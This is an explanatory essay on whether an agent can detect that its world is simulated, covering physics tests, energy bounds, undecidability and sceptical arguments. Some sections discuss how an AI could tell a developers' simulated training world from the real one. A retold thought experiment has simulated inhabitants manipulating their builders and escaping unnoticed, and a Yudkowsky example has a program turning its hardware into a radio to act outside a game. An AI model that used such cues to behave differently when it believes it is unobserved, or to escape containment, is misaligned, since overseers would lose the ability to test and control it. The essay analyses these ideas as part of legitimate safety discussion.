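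Bostrom's stronger objection is that covering the whole observable universe with a uniform grid would be absurdly wasteful. He expects builders to use something like generative AI, which would produce believable sensory impressions from a rough model of each person's surroundings. Such a simulation might have no grid to find, but it would have to keep everyone's impressions consistent, the same problem Chalmers raised about faking a video call.

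Beane and colleagues conclude more generally that the inhabitants could always, in principle, discover the simulation. They reason that if the builder's universe is finite, so are its resources, and the spacing of any grid must be greater than zero. But the spacing could still be too small for the inhabitants to measure, since their instruments are finite too. In the cosmic-ray case, the leftover radiation from the Big Bang also makes the grid harder to detect by removing the particles that would show it most clearly.

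Finding a cubic pattern would be much better evidence of a simulation than a drifting constant, but it would not be proof. An unknown field that pointed in a fixed direction through space could also break rotational symmetry, and space might have a grid that nobody built. Beane and colleagues say that physicists have taken little interest in natural grids because many quantities would have to be finely tuned to keep such a grid consistent with tests of relativity. They argue that a simulation like the one they describe would avoid this problem.

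### Rendering on demand and the double slit

In *On testing the simulation theory* (2017), Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues imagine a builder who saves resources by rendering only what observers see, when they see it. The computation needed then depends on how many observers there are and how much detail they see, and hardly at all on the size of the universe or of any underlying grid. The cosmic-ray test could not detect this builder.

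Campbell and colleagues add the more specific assumption that the program decides the outcome of an experiment when the information becomes available to a conscious observer, not when a machine detects it. Their experiments test this with variations on the double-slit experiment.

In the ordinary double-slit experiment, a physicist sends photons one at a time through a barrier with two slits. The photons gradually build up a pattern of stripes on a screen, as waves would. If a detector registers which slit each photon went through, the stripes vanish. According to standard quantum mechanics, this happens because the photons interact with the detector, whether or not anyone keeps the results. Campbell and colleagues predict that the stripes will vanish only if information about which slit each photon went through is available when somebody looks at the screen.

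Campbell and colleagues' simplest experiment leaves the detectors on but unplugs the cables to the recording device. They predict stripes on the screen, contrary to standard quantum mechanics. In another experiment, one USB drive stores the data on which slit each particle went through, and a second stores the pattern on the screen. The experimenters make many such pairs, destroy half of the slit drives at random and only then look at the patterns. Campbell and colleagues predict stripes in the patterns whose slit drives were destroyed.

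A third experiment uses pairs of entangled photons, which share information about the slits. The first photon hits the screen. Its twin then reaches a beam splitter, a partly reflecting mirror that either preserves the slit information or sends the photon on a path that erases it, with equal chances. Campbell and colleagues calculate that the position of the first hit, *x*, would predict what happens to the twin. If *a* is the distance between stripes, the probability that the information survives is

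1 / (1 + 2cos²(π*x*/*a*)).

This probability is 1/3 at the centre of a bright stripe and 1 at the centre of a dark one, whereas standard quantum mechanics gives 1/2 everywhere. When the information is erased, the twin can arrive at either of two detectors. The hits that go with one detector form stripes, and those that go with the other form stripes exactly in the gaps between them. Together the hits form no pattern, so the stripes appear only when someone sorts the hits by detector.

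The fourth experiment is meant to force the builder into an inconsistency. The experimenter sees where the first photon landed and then has about half a minute to decide whether to preserve or erase the slit information. Suppose the hits form stripes if she will erase the information and spread evenly if she will preserve it. She can then adopt a contrary rule, preserving the information if the hit is in the bright half of the striped pattern and erasing it if the hit is in the dark half.

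Under this rule, a hit in the bright half must come from the even spread, which puts 50% of hits there. A hit in the dark half must come from the striped pattern, which puts about 18% there. Every photon must land in one half or the other, but the two probabilities add up to only about 68%, so the original supposition must be false. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the experiment must produce something new, such as a discontinuity or evidence that the program responds to the observer.

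This conclusion assumes that the unsorted hits form stripes when the information is erased. In standard quantum mechanics, the hits spread evenly whatever the experimenter decides, so the contradiction never arises. Campbell and colleagues would count an even spread as a strong sign of simulation if stripes had appeared when she waited to look, but standard theory predicts an even spread in that case too.

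The argument also assumes that her decision comes from outside the program. A builder who computes her brain could work out what she will do before choosing where the photon lands.

People have started to run the experiments, but nobody appears to have published a result. The PRLog press release *New Quantum Experiments to Test Simulation Hypothesis and its Connection to Consciousness* (2024) says that researchers at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, were carrying out five. *Thomas Warren Campbell*, an article in the Psi Encyclopedia, a psychical-research reference site, says that official material from Campbell's organisation still described the programme as ongoing in April 2026.

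The same article reports a private communication from David Chartrand, the organisation's executive director according to its public materials. He said that seven experiments over three years at Polytechnique Montréal had falsified one version of Campbell's hypothesis. Chartrand had no obvious reason to invent a negative result, but others can't check which version failed or how until someone publishes the data. A contributor to the online physics discussion *Variations of the Double Slit?* says that earlier experiments had marked which slit photons took without recording it, and found no stripes. A forum post is weak evidence, but this one agrees with standard theory.

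A published failure to find stripes would not rule out most forms of rendering on demand, because a builder could compute a result only when somebody looks and still use the ordinary rules of quantum mechanics to choose it. If stripes did appear, physicists would have to revise their theory, but they could do so without assuming a builder. The physicist Eugene Wigner, for example, once held, without assuming a simulation, that consciousness plays a part in quantum measurement.

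### Faults and eavesdropping in the builder's machine

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard look for traces of the machine running the simulation. Programming errors are common in video games, where objects sometimes pass through each other or a character stops at an obstacle that isn't there. Inhabitants of a badly programmed world might notice similar errors in its physics.

Even a perfect program can produce errors if it runs on faulty hardware. On Earth, radiation sometimes changes bits in a computer's memory, and the same could happen to the builder's machine if its error correction were too weak. If one part of the machine were more exposed than another, errors would be more common in some simulated processes than in others. The inhabitants might then learn something about the builder's surroundings as well as about the program.

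Whether the builder can watch the inhabitants without leaving a trace depends on the kind of computer running the simulation. A classical computer can copy any part of its memory without changing it. The builder can pause the program, read everything and start it again, and the inhabitants' world will continue exactly as it would have, so no experiment inside it can reveal that the builder looked.

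A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and measuring a qubit generally changes it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think that a simulation of our world would probably need a quantum computer, because classical computers seem to take impractically long to simulate many quantum effects. A builder using one could not read the whole simulation without disturbing it. Measuring the positions of the electrons in an object precisely enough would destroy the object. Measuring only a small random sample of the qubits would still introduce errors that physicists might detect.

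Brassard helped invent quantum key distribution, which lets two people create a secret code and check for eavesdroppers by looking for errors of this kind. Alice sends Bob a series of photons, each carrying one bit in one of two formats that she picks at random. Bob also picks a format at random for each measurement, and they keep only the bits where their formats matched. A spy who measures a photon on the way has to guess the format. The guess is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess gives Bob the wrong bit half the time. If the spy measures every photon, a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will disagree.

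If the builder measured 1% of the photons in this way, 0.25% of the bits would disagree. Alice and Bob would first blame their equipment, which also makes errors. But suppose they improved it, shielded it and searched for spies, and the error rate never fell below 0.25%. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard say Alice and Bob should then conclude that they have misunderstood the physics of their world or that someone outside it is watching. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard recall that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found unexplained noise in their antenna, which turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang. On that precedent, Alice and Bob should suspect new physics first.

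The noise would reveal only a builder who sampled carelessly, because a careful one could avoid causing it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that human thoughts and actions are encoded redundantly in large-scale, classical information. The builder could follow them by measuring a tiny part of the simulation. It could then see who was planning a delicate quantum experiment and leave that experiment alone. It could also divert quantum information into a circuit of its own and feed something else back in, which would defeat any encryption the inhabitants used.

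### What a null result excludes

Each of these tests checks the combined claim that the world is simulated, that the builder uses a particular method, and that the resulting flaw is unpatched and large enough for the inhabitants to measure. If a test finds nothing, at least one part of the claim is false, but the test doesn't show which. Similarly, a teacher who suspects that a pupil copied an essay and finds no matching sentences on one website can rule out word-for-word copying from that site, but the pupil may have used another site or changed the wording.

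| Test | Method it assumes | What a null result excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the constants of nature (Barrow) | The builder lets errors build up and corrects them later | Drifts large enough for current instruments to measure |
| Highest-energy cosmic rays (Beane and colleagues) | The builder computes space on a cubic grid | Grids coarse enough to affect the cosmic rays observed |
| Double slit with unread data (Campbell and colleagues) | The program settles outcomes when a conscious observer could learn them | That particular rule for rendering |
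| Noise in quantum experiments (Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard) | The builder measures random qubits in a quantum computer | Sampling frequent enough to exceed the experiment's own error rate |

None of these exclusions covers a builder who fakes instrument readings or removes every flaw before anyone notices it. They also do not amount to a case against simulation in general, because the tests assume different builders. For example, excluding both a coarse grid and Campbell's rendering rule does not rule out a builder who uses neither.

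The same problem affects evidence that seems to favour simulation. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard suggest that our failure to find any trace of extraterrestrial civilisations may be the most convincing sign that we are simulated. A builder who used simplified physics far from the Earth might leave no way for life to arise there. But the claim that we are simulated and that the builder simplified physics in this way competes with simpler ones, for example that life is rare or that civilisations seldom travel far.

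Null results can still show how capable a builder would have to be. If our world runs on a cubic grid, the cosmic-ray bound means that the builder can simulate it at a spacing of about 10⁻¹² femtometres or less. Detecting more energetic particles could raise this minimum capability. The bound sets no minimum for a builder that doesn't use a grid.

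## The view that an agent can recognise a world that is not simulated

Some writers think an agent can recognise that nobody is computing its world, not just rule out one method of simulation at a time. One argument is that the structure of such a world would differ from anything a builder is likely to make. The other is that computing our world might take more energy than any builder has, or might be impossible for any computer.

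### Signs of a world that stands on its own

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, give the structural argument in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (2025). They consider an AI whose developers train it in a series of increasingly large simulated worlds, hoping it will never be sure it has reached the real one. They think the AI would know when it had reached the real world, and they list the signs it would use to tell.

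An unsimulated world must be large enough to contain an explanation of how the agent came to exist. An agent living in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up blocks and build with them, might find signposts written in English. The game's rules could not produce English or a mind like the agent's, so both must have come from outside the game. In our world, the agent would find chip factories, the programmers who wrote its code and the fossils of the programmers' ancestors. Together these provide a plausible history of the agent that requires nothing from outside our world.

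The unsimulated world must contain the machine that runs the agent. Most games and training environments use far less computation than the AI that acts in them, so no computer inside them could run that AI. An agent in such an environment could conclude that its mind was running elsewhere. The real world has room for the agent's computer and a vast number of others.

To measure how much computation its world can perform, the agent would need a process whose result it can check, such as finding the factors of a very large number. Stirring a tank of water would not be enough. Predicting every eddy would take an enormous calculation, and the water produces the eddies at once, but a builder could show the agent eddies that only look right.

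Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the laws of an unsimulated world to be simple. Minecraft needs separate rules for what a furnace does to sand and what wheat does to a cow, and its full program is probably longer than a statement of the laws of physics. A world with that many separate rules looks like a game with an agent added to it.

This can be made more exact by giving each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. The hypothesis "these laws hold" is shorter than "these laws hold in a program, on a machine, in another world with its own laws". If the second takes 20 more bits, it starts out about a million times less probable.

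The figure of 20 bits is an illustration, and nobody knows the real one. If the outer world also has simple laws, and those laws tend to produce builders, then the hypothesis that our world is simulated may not be much longer than the hypothesis that it isn't. Bostrom's method of counting simulated and unsimulated people ignores the length of each hypothesis. Simple laws are also easy to program, so a builder who wanted a rich world for little effort might choose them.

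Another sign that a world is not simulated is available only to an agent much cleverer than people. Suppose the agent makes a brilliant series of trades on the stock market, and people respond with a billion trades over the next day. Developers could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but it would be much harder for them to fake a billion human responses to a strategy they don't understand. A builder cleverer than the agent would not have this difficulty.

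These signs are much stronger evidence when missing than when present. An agent has very good evidence that it is simulated if its world could not possibly contain the agent's own computer. But finding that the world could contain that computer shows only that the agent's builder, if there is one, could provide such a world or a convincing imitation.

### When the inhabitants are cleverer than the builder

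In a thought experiment familiar to people who write about AI, the people inside the simulation are more intelligent than its builders. Their world is like ours, except that the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests. One night, one star each second starts to become exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes are evenly spaced only as seen from the Earth. People write down a 1 for brighter and a 0 for dimmer, and in seven weeks they collect about 4.2 million bits. The pattern nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests a picture made of rows.

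After years of work, the leading theory is that the picture shows objects in a space with five dimensions, projected onto a flat grid. Ten years after the first message, a second picture arrives from the stars, in which the objects have moved slightly, as the theory allows. The third shows how their motion is changing. By the fifth picture, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see. The physics they have worked out would allow computers far more powerful than any they could build, and they become reasonably certain that their universe is running on one.

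Later pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach the inhabitants the word "rock". The builders are rather dim and very slow. Half a billion years pass inside the simulation during three of the builders' days, so the inhabitants have about 1,900 years to think for every second the builders have. They study the builders' psychology, talk their way onto the builders' internet and arrange to have machines made outside the simulation, without the builders ever noticing.

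The builders in this story have much more computing power than the inhabitants and could presumably read their minds, but they are less intelligent and don't look. An agent in the inhabitants' position may learn a great deal from very little evidence. Each bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses, but at that rate 20 bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis in a million. Scientists normally learn far less from each bit.

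However, an agent cannot learn about the outside world from an observation that has no correlation with it, no matter how intelligent the agent is. The inhabitants in the story found out about the builders' physics because the builders sent them pictures of it. If the builders had stayed silent, even the cleverest inhabitants could have analysed only their own world and whatever artefacts it contained. The story is also fictional, so the inhabitants' theory is correct because the author made it so. The story illustrates how a clever agent could expose a careless builder, but it gives no method for recognising a world that has no builder.

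### The energy needed to simulate the Earth

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza approaches the question through the builder's energy supply. He starts from the principle that information is physical, meaning that a computer has to store it somewhere and use energy to process it. He then combines two results from physics.

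One is a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a region of radius *R* that contains energy *E* (including the energy equivalent of its mass), the maximum number of bits is

*I* = 2π*ER* / (*ħc* ln 2),

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. The other is a minimum price for erasing information. A computer that works at temperature *T* has to give off at least *kT* ln 2 of energy for each bit it erases, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza generously assumes that the computer is as cold as empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Multiplying the number of bits by the price of one bit gives the energy needed to set up the simulation. He does this for three cases.

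| What the builder simulates | Finest detail | Information | Minimum energy to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ erg |
| The Earth, in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ erg |
| The Earth, at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10³⁵ erg |

An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule. The energy in the first row is about 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe, so a universe like ours could not begin to simulate another one in full. Simulating the Earth in full detail would take roughly the energy released by converting a star cluster of several hundred thousand solar masses entirely into energy, and the builder would have to use about the same amount again at every step of the calculation.

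For the low-resolution Earth, Vazza asks how coarse the simulation could be without contradicting any experiment. The most energetic cosmic rays have the shortest wavelengths and would reveal the finest detail, but they penetrate only the atmosphere. Neutrinos can pass through the whole Earth, and the most energetic one detected so far had an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm. At that resolution, the builder could set up the simulation with the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes. Vazza accepts that a fairly advanced civilisation might manage this.

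Vazza objects that the third case would take too long to run. The program has to advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds to follow such a neutrino. Vazza assumes the builder has the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a black hole with a radius of about a nanometre and the mass of a large asteroid. Even on that computer, one simulated second would take between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 1.3 million to 100 million years (the paper gives 14 million for the lower figure, apparently because of a conversion error). Running the simulation in real time would take 10⁷³ to 10⁷⁵ ergs per second, enough to use up all the energy in the visible universe within a few days.

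Vazza's results depend heavily on the size of the time step. When he changes it to 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, each simulated second takes between 40 and 10,000 seconds to compute. The power needed falls to between 10⁴⁴ and 10⁴⁷ ergs per second, comparable to that of a bright quasar. He considers this impossible too, because the builder would have to feed all that power steadily into a microscopic black hole. But a slow simulation would look the same from inside as a fast one. The energy requirement per bit also applies only to erasing information. Vazza notes that a computer can in principle avoid it by working reversibly, although correcting errors always involves some erasing.

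Bostrom replies that criticisms like Vazza's wrongly assume a comprehensive simulation, when the builder only has to compute what the inhabitants will observe. Even Vazza's least demanding case requires simulating the whole interior of the planet at the scale of a neutrino's wavelength. A builder that computed only observations would leave out the rock and compute a flash of light in the detector. Vazza allows something similar for the rest of the universe, remarking in a footnote that the builder could keep astronomers busy with fake data for a modest amount of extra computing. If the builder can fake what a telescope records, it is hard to see why it could not fake what a neutrino detector records.

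Edge and Brown (2026) made a similar complaint in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary in the journal that had published Vazza's paper. They called his paper technically impressive but said it didn't address the basic premise of Bostrom's hypothesis. Vazza (2026) replied on social media that he stood by his conclusion.

A second reply is that the builder's physics may differ from ours, and Vazza largely agrees. He used a computer to generate a million imaginary universes with random values for six constants, including the speed of light, the strength of gravity and the universe's expansion rate, each of which could vary across 40 orders of magnitude. He then looked for universes in which somebody could run the low-resolution Earth in real time on roughly the power of one nuclear reactor, scaled to that universe. Some combinations worked, but their constants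 differed from ours by orders of magnitude, and it remains unclear whether anything could live in such universes.

If the builder's world had entirely different laws, and not just different constants, even this exercise would be impossible. Vazza compares the inhabitants of a simulation with conscious creatures inside the video game Pac-Man. These creatures would have no notion of gravity or a third dimension, and would probably measure energy in the pellets they eat. They might correctly guess that they were in a simulation and still have no idea what resources its builder had.

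The calculation is therefore good evidence against builders in a universe like ours who compute the whole Earth down to the scale of the neutrino, such as descendants of ours who try to reproduce their history in physical detail. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a related conclusion without energy figures in *On whether we’re living in a simulation*. He argues, much as Chalmers does about perfect simulations, that anyone simulating us is presumably in a larger universe than ours, which would rule out our descendants. He mentions low-resolution simulations as a possible way around this argument, but finds them confusing.

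### A method that fails on some quantum systems

In 2017 some news outlets reported that scientists had proved we are not living in a simulation. The paper behind the story, Ringel and Kovrizhin's *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (2017), concerns quantum Monte Carlo, one method of calculation that physicists use.

A quantum system with many particles has far too many configurations for a computer to go through one by one. Quantum Monte Carlo gives each configuration a weight and estimates the total from a random sample, much as a pollster estimates an election result. This works well if no weight is negative. In some systems, however, many weights are negative or complex, and the weights nearly cancel. Suppose the positive weights add up to 1,000,001 and the negative ones to -1,000,000. The answer is 1, but a sample that gets each sum right to within one part in a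 thousand can still be off by about 1,000 on each. Physicists call this the sign problem.

The number of samples needed rises very quickly as the system grows. If the fraction that survives the cancellation halves with each added particle, each particle roughly quadruples that number. Ten particles would then take about a million samples, and fifty would take about 10³⁰.

Physicists can sometimes remove the negative weights by describing the same system in different variables. Ringel and Kovrizhin argue that for certain systems no such change can remove them if each new variable depends only on a small neighbourhood of the old ones. Their main example is a form of the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs when particles confined to a thin layer behave collectively in a strong magnetic field. Along each edge of the layer, ripples travel in one direction only.

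The argument is by contradiction. If this system had a description with no negative weights, the calculation would move forward by repeatedly applying a table of ordinary numbers, none of them negative. The solutions for such a table come in mirror-image pairs, so for every ripple that travels one way along an edge, another must travel the opposite way along the same edge. The actual system has no such opposite ripple, so the description cannot exist.

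This rules out one family of methods. Ringel and Kovrizhin set aside approaches that use non-local changes of variable, and they remark that proving an obstacle to every kind of classical simulation is not a well-defined task. In *Geometric and computational aspects of chiral topological quantum matter*, Golan (2021) later extended the result to a broad class of similar systems and to another version of the Monte Carlo method, used for particles such as electrons, but other ways of computing these systems remain possible.

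Bostrom's most direct reply to the news reports is that the builder could use a quantum computer, which doesn't sample weights in this way. A builder could also fake the measurements in the few laboratories that study the effect. And a method that takes exponentially long is still possible. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson uses the same kind of information limit as Vazza to estimate that about 10¹²² qubits would describe the entire observable universe. A quantum computer of that size could simulate it, and an ordinary computer could do so to high precision in about 2 to the power of 10¹²² steps. Nobody in a universe like ours could finish such a calculation, but Aaronson argues that because the number is finite, nothing in known physics rules out the simulation in principle.

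### Truths that no program can prove

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They conclude that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible, whatever computer the builder has. Their argument starts with the final theory of physics that many physicists hope to find, which would combine gravity with quantum mechanics.

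1. Suppose that this theory is a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Space and time are among the things it derives.
2. The theory has to be consistent, to be capable of expressing ordinary arithmetic and to account for every physical phenomenon.
3. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable. It also cannot prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski showed that it cannot define what it is for its own statements to be true, and Gregory Chaitin showed that it cannot settle certain questions about complexity beyond a fixed limit.
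4. Some physical truths must therefore lie beyond the theory. Faizal and colleagues suggest that the exact microscopic states of black holes are among them.
5. A complete account of nature must add something that no mechanical procedure can supply. They call it an external truth predicate, a standard that marks statements as true without deriving them, and they hold that it is at work in nature itself.
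6. A simulation is a mechanical procedure. It could reproduce only the derivable part of physics, so our universe cannot be one.

To support the fifth step, Faizal and colleagues list questions in physics that no general procedure can answer. One is whether a given quantum material has an energy gap, a minimum energy needed to excite it. Another is whether a given system of many particles will eventually settle into thermal equilibrium. They also appeal to an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths no algorithm could reach.

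The first gap in the argument is between its third and fourth steps. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some truths about numbers are unprovable, but it doesn't imply that any particular fact about black holes is unprovable. Faizal and colleagues assert that connection without deriving it. They also overstate Chaitin's result by treating it as a limit on proving every sufficiently complex statement. A formal system can easily prove that a random billion-digit number equals itself, which is a very complex statement by their measure. Chaitin's result is that, above a certain level of complexity, the system cannot prove that any particular number is that complex.

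A bigger gap lies between what a program can prove and what it can do. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives to the next step, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead. No procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But a computer can easily run any pattern without knowing how it will end, because it only has to count neighbours to work out the next step.

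Redden's paper is a short comment by a single author working independently, but the argument is elementary and anyone can check it. It also applies to the examples from physics. The general question about energy gaps concerns a material as it becomes infinitely large, and the question about equilibrium concerns what eventually happens. A builder who simulates a finite piece of material for a finite time doesn't need to answer either. Unprovable truths would stop a simulation only if what happens in nature from one moment to the next depended on settling one of them. That would require hypercomputation, meaning computation that no ordinary computer can do, and Redden points out that nobody has found evidence of it in physics.

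Penrose believes that physics is uncomputable in this sense. According to Aaronson, he usually supports the idea with a 1980s paper by Robert Geroch and James Hartle. Some proposed theories of quantum gravity add up contributions from every possible shape of four-dimensional space, and no algorithm can always tell whether two such shapes are the same. Aaronson finds this unconvincing and thinks that recent work on quantum gravity suggests the opposite. Many hypothetical machines for solving uncomputable problems need so much energy in so small a space that they would collapse into black holes.

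Aaronson asks why, if Penrose is right, a larger universe whose physics is also uncomputable couldn't simulate ours. If physical processes can solve problems that no algorithm can, a builder might have a machine that uses the same ability. If we discovered such processes, we could infer that our builder, if we have one, uses something more powerful than an ordinary computer. Faizal and colleagues rule this out only by defining a simulation as something an algorithm produces. The inhabitants of a world running on the more powerful machine would still be simulated, and the logical argument would not help them find out.

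### How much survives if the builder is stronger

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI will know "with great confidence" that it has left its synthetic environment, meaning one made by human developers. In a footnote they concede that a superintelligence might still worry a little about a larger simulation, run by more advanced beings outside the universe it can see. Part of their answer is that it would have no particular reason to think those beings cared how it treated humans. That may be a good reason for the AI to ignore such a simulation when it decides what to do, but it isn't evidence that the AI is not in one.

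Suppose an agent starts by giving 50% probability to an unsimulated world, 40% to a small simulation without the signs and 10% to a large simulation that has them. Finding all the signs rules out the small simulation and leaves the other two possibilities in the same ratio of five to one. The agent's confidence that its world is unsimulated should therefore rise to about 83%, and its confidence that it is in the large simulation should rise to about 17%. How much the signs should reassure the agent depends on how probable it thought a powerful builder was before it looked.

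A builder with access to the agent's mind might not need to provide the signs. When the agent decided to measure how much computing power its world contains, the builder could insert a false memory of measuring it and finding plenty. The agent could defend itself by making many of its later decisions depend on the result, so that a false result would cause widespread failures. The builder would then have to find and repair each failure as it arose, while the agent learned new ways of checking. This would require a very detailed understanding of the agent's mind, but no one has shown that a builder could not have it.

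The signs limit how much computation a powerful builder can save. Bostrom argues that simulators with limited computing power would prefer many worlds that need little of it to a few that need a lot. A world that really contained vast spare computing power would be among the most demanding to simulate, and its inhabitants could make it more demanding still by building computers and running their own simulations. Bostrom suggests that the builders would step in to prevent this, or would end the simulated civilisation soon after its demands became excessive. An agent that kept building larger computers without interference would have some evidence against a builder trying to save computation, provided that its computers were really doing the calculations they appeared to do.

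## The view that a weaker reasoner cannot settle the matter

An agent that keeps building larger computers learns something from the lack of interference only if it can predict that a builder would have interfered. Suppose a builder would interfere with probability *q*, and nobody would interfere in an unsimulated world. Seeing no interference then has a likelihood ratio of 1 − *q* for being simulated versus not. An agent that starts out 50% confident that it is simulated should drop to about 9% if *q* is 0.9, but only to about 47% if *q* is 0.1. To estimate *q*, the agent has to judge how a being that may be far more intelligent than itself would behave.

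If the agent can't make that judgement, it may be unable to settle whether it is simulated. This is even harder if the builder supplied the agent's evidence about computers, or even its ability to reason.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI, gives the general rule that in any activity too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The rule is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling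 him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win. As they improved it, they became more confident that it would succeed and less able to say how. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will make, so you give each a probability of 5%. Somebody then replaces it with a machine that picks one of the 20 at random. Your prediction of the next move is the same for both machines, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat its replacement. A move that looks like a blunder probably is one if the random machine made it, but if Deep Blue made it, you have probably overlooked something.

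An agent should treat apparent mistakes in its world the same way. Suppose it knew that its builder was far more intelligent than itself and determined to hide. If it then saw a stone fall upwards, it should hesitate to conclude that the builder had slipped. A hallucination, an unknown law of nature or a deliberate display would each be a more likely explanation.

Vinge's principle assumes that the weaker party has limited time. A reader's comment on the Arbital page points out that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and predict every move. A simulated agent could not predict its builder this way, because it has no copy of the builder's mind. The principle also applies only to an advantage in intelligence. The builders who sent pictures through the stars had an enormous machine but were dim and slow, and the people inside it could predict them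 well enough to manipulate them.

If the agent knew that a more intelligent builder wanted to stay hidden, it could expect the builder to hide the simulation well, even without knowing how. Being unable to think of a way to fake a neutrino detector would hardly count against that prediction. But just as Deep Blue cannot win a chess game with only a king left, the builder may face a task that no amount of intelligence could accomplish on the machine it has.

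The agent can't make this prediction if it doesn't know what the builder wants, but it may still be able to make weaker ones. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for. Spare energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so the agent has some reason to expect even an unknown builder not to waste them. It has less reason to expect the builder to hide the simulation, because hiding it helps with only some goals, such as running a study that the inhabitants would spoil by finding out.

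Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, doubts that we can assume anything about builders' aims. He is moderately confident that he is not simulated, partly because his experiences are rich and coherent, and he thinks most programs that generate a simulated subject would give it poorer and more chaotic ones. If someone objects that builders would want to make rich worlds, Schwarz asks what entitles us to believe that, or to believe that there are builders at all, since random fluctuations of matter might have produced the computer. But this doubt also counts against his own estimate of what most such programs would be like, because he has to guess which programs get run, and that depends largely on what builders want.

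### Options the agent cannot imagine

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a broader difficulty. An agent is cognitively uncontainable for us if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, a novice who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against a perfect player.

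But even a simple game is part of a complicated world. Yudkowsky imagines a program that switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The opponent was right about noughts and crosses but had assumed that the program could act only within the game.

In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if we saw it. An 11th-century householder could understand cooling a house with water from a nearby river. But if someone showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining it, he wouldn't know that it would work.

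A builder who controls the agent's physics is the extreme case. The householder and the engineer lived under the same laws of nature, so the householder or his descendants could have discovered the facts he lacked. A builder chooses the laws inside the simulation but works under other laws outside it, which the agent may never have observed. The novice can rule out the chess computer upsetting the board because he knows what such computers can physically do, but the simulated agent has never seen the builder's surroundings and can't rule out methods in the same way. Humans have thought of rendering on demand, editing memories and rewinding, and the agent has no reason to think these are the only methods.

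An agent that can't list a more capable builder's methods can't list the obstacles the builder faces either, so its ignorance of the builder's limits doesn't show that the builder has none. Similarly, someone who doesn't know physics might be unable to tell from a sketch that a perpetual-motion machine wouldn't work, but that doesn't make the machine possible.

### The fawn, the needle and the infant

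Philosophers of religion have debated a similar problem for more than forty years. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and dies after days of agony. However hard we look, we can see no good purpose that its suffering serves. Rowe concluded that there probably is none, and therefore that a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who would have prevented pointless suffering, probably doesn't exist. Perrine reports in *Skeptical Theism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that philosophers call the step from seeing no purpose to concluding that there probably is none a "noseeum" inference, after an insect that is usually too small to see.

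Sceptical theists reply that if God exists, we should not expect to understand God's reasons. In 1984 Stephen Wykstra proposed a condition for inferring "there is none" from "I see none". Perrine and Wykstra restate it in their 2017 book chapter *Skeptical Theism*. On their version, a person may say "it appears that *p*" because of what she has observed only if she can reasonably believe that, given her faculties and how she has used them, her observations would probably have been noticeably different if *p* were false.

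Suppose a doctor drops a needle, then looks at it closely and sees no germs. She can't conclude that it appears to be free of germs, because it would look the same to her if it were covered in them. Wykstra suggested that God's wisdom exceeds ours roughly as an adult's exceeds that of a one-month-old infant. An infant in pain cannot see why its parents allow a doctor to hurt it, even if they have an excellent reason. So by Wykstra's condition, Rowe cannot say that the fawn's suffering appears to have no purpose just because he sees none.

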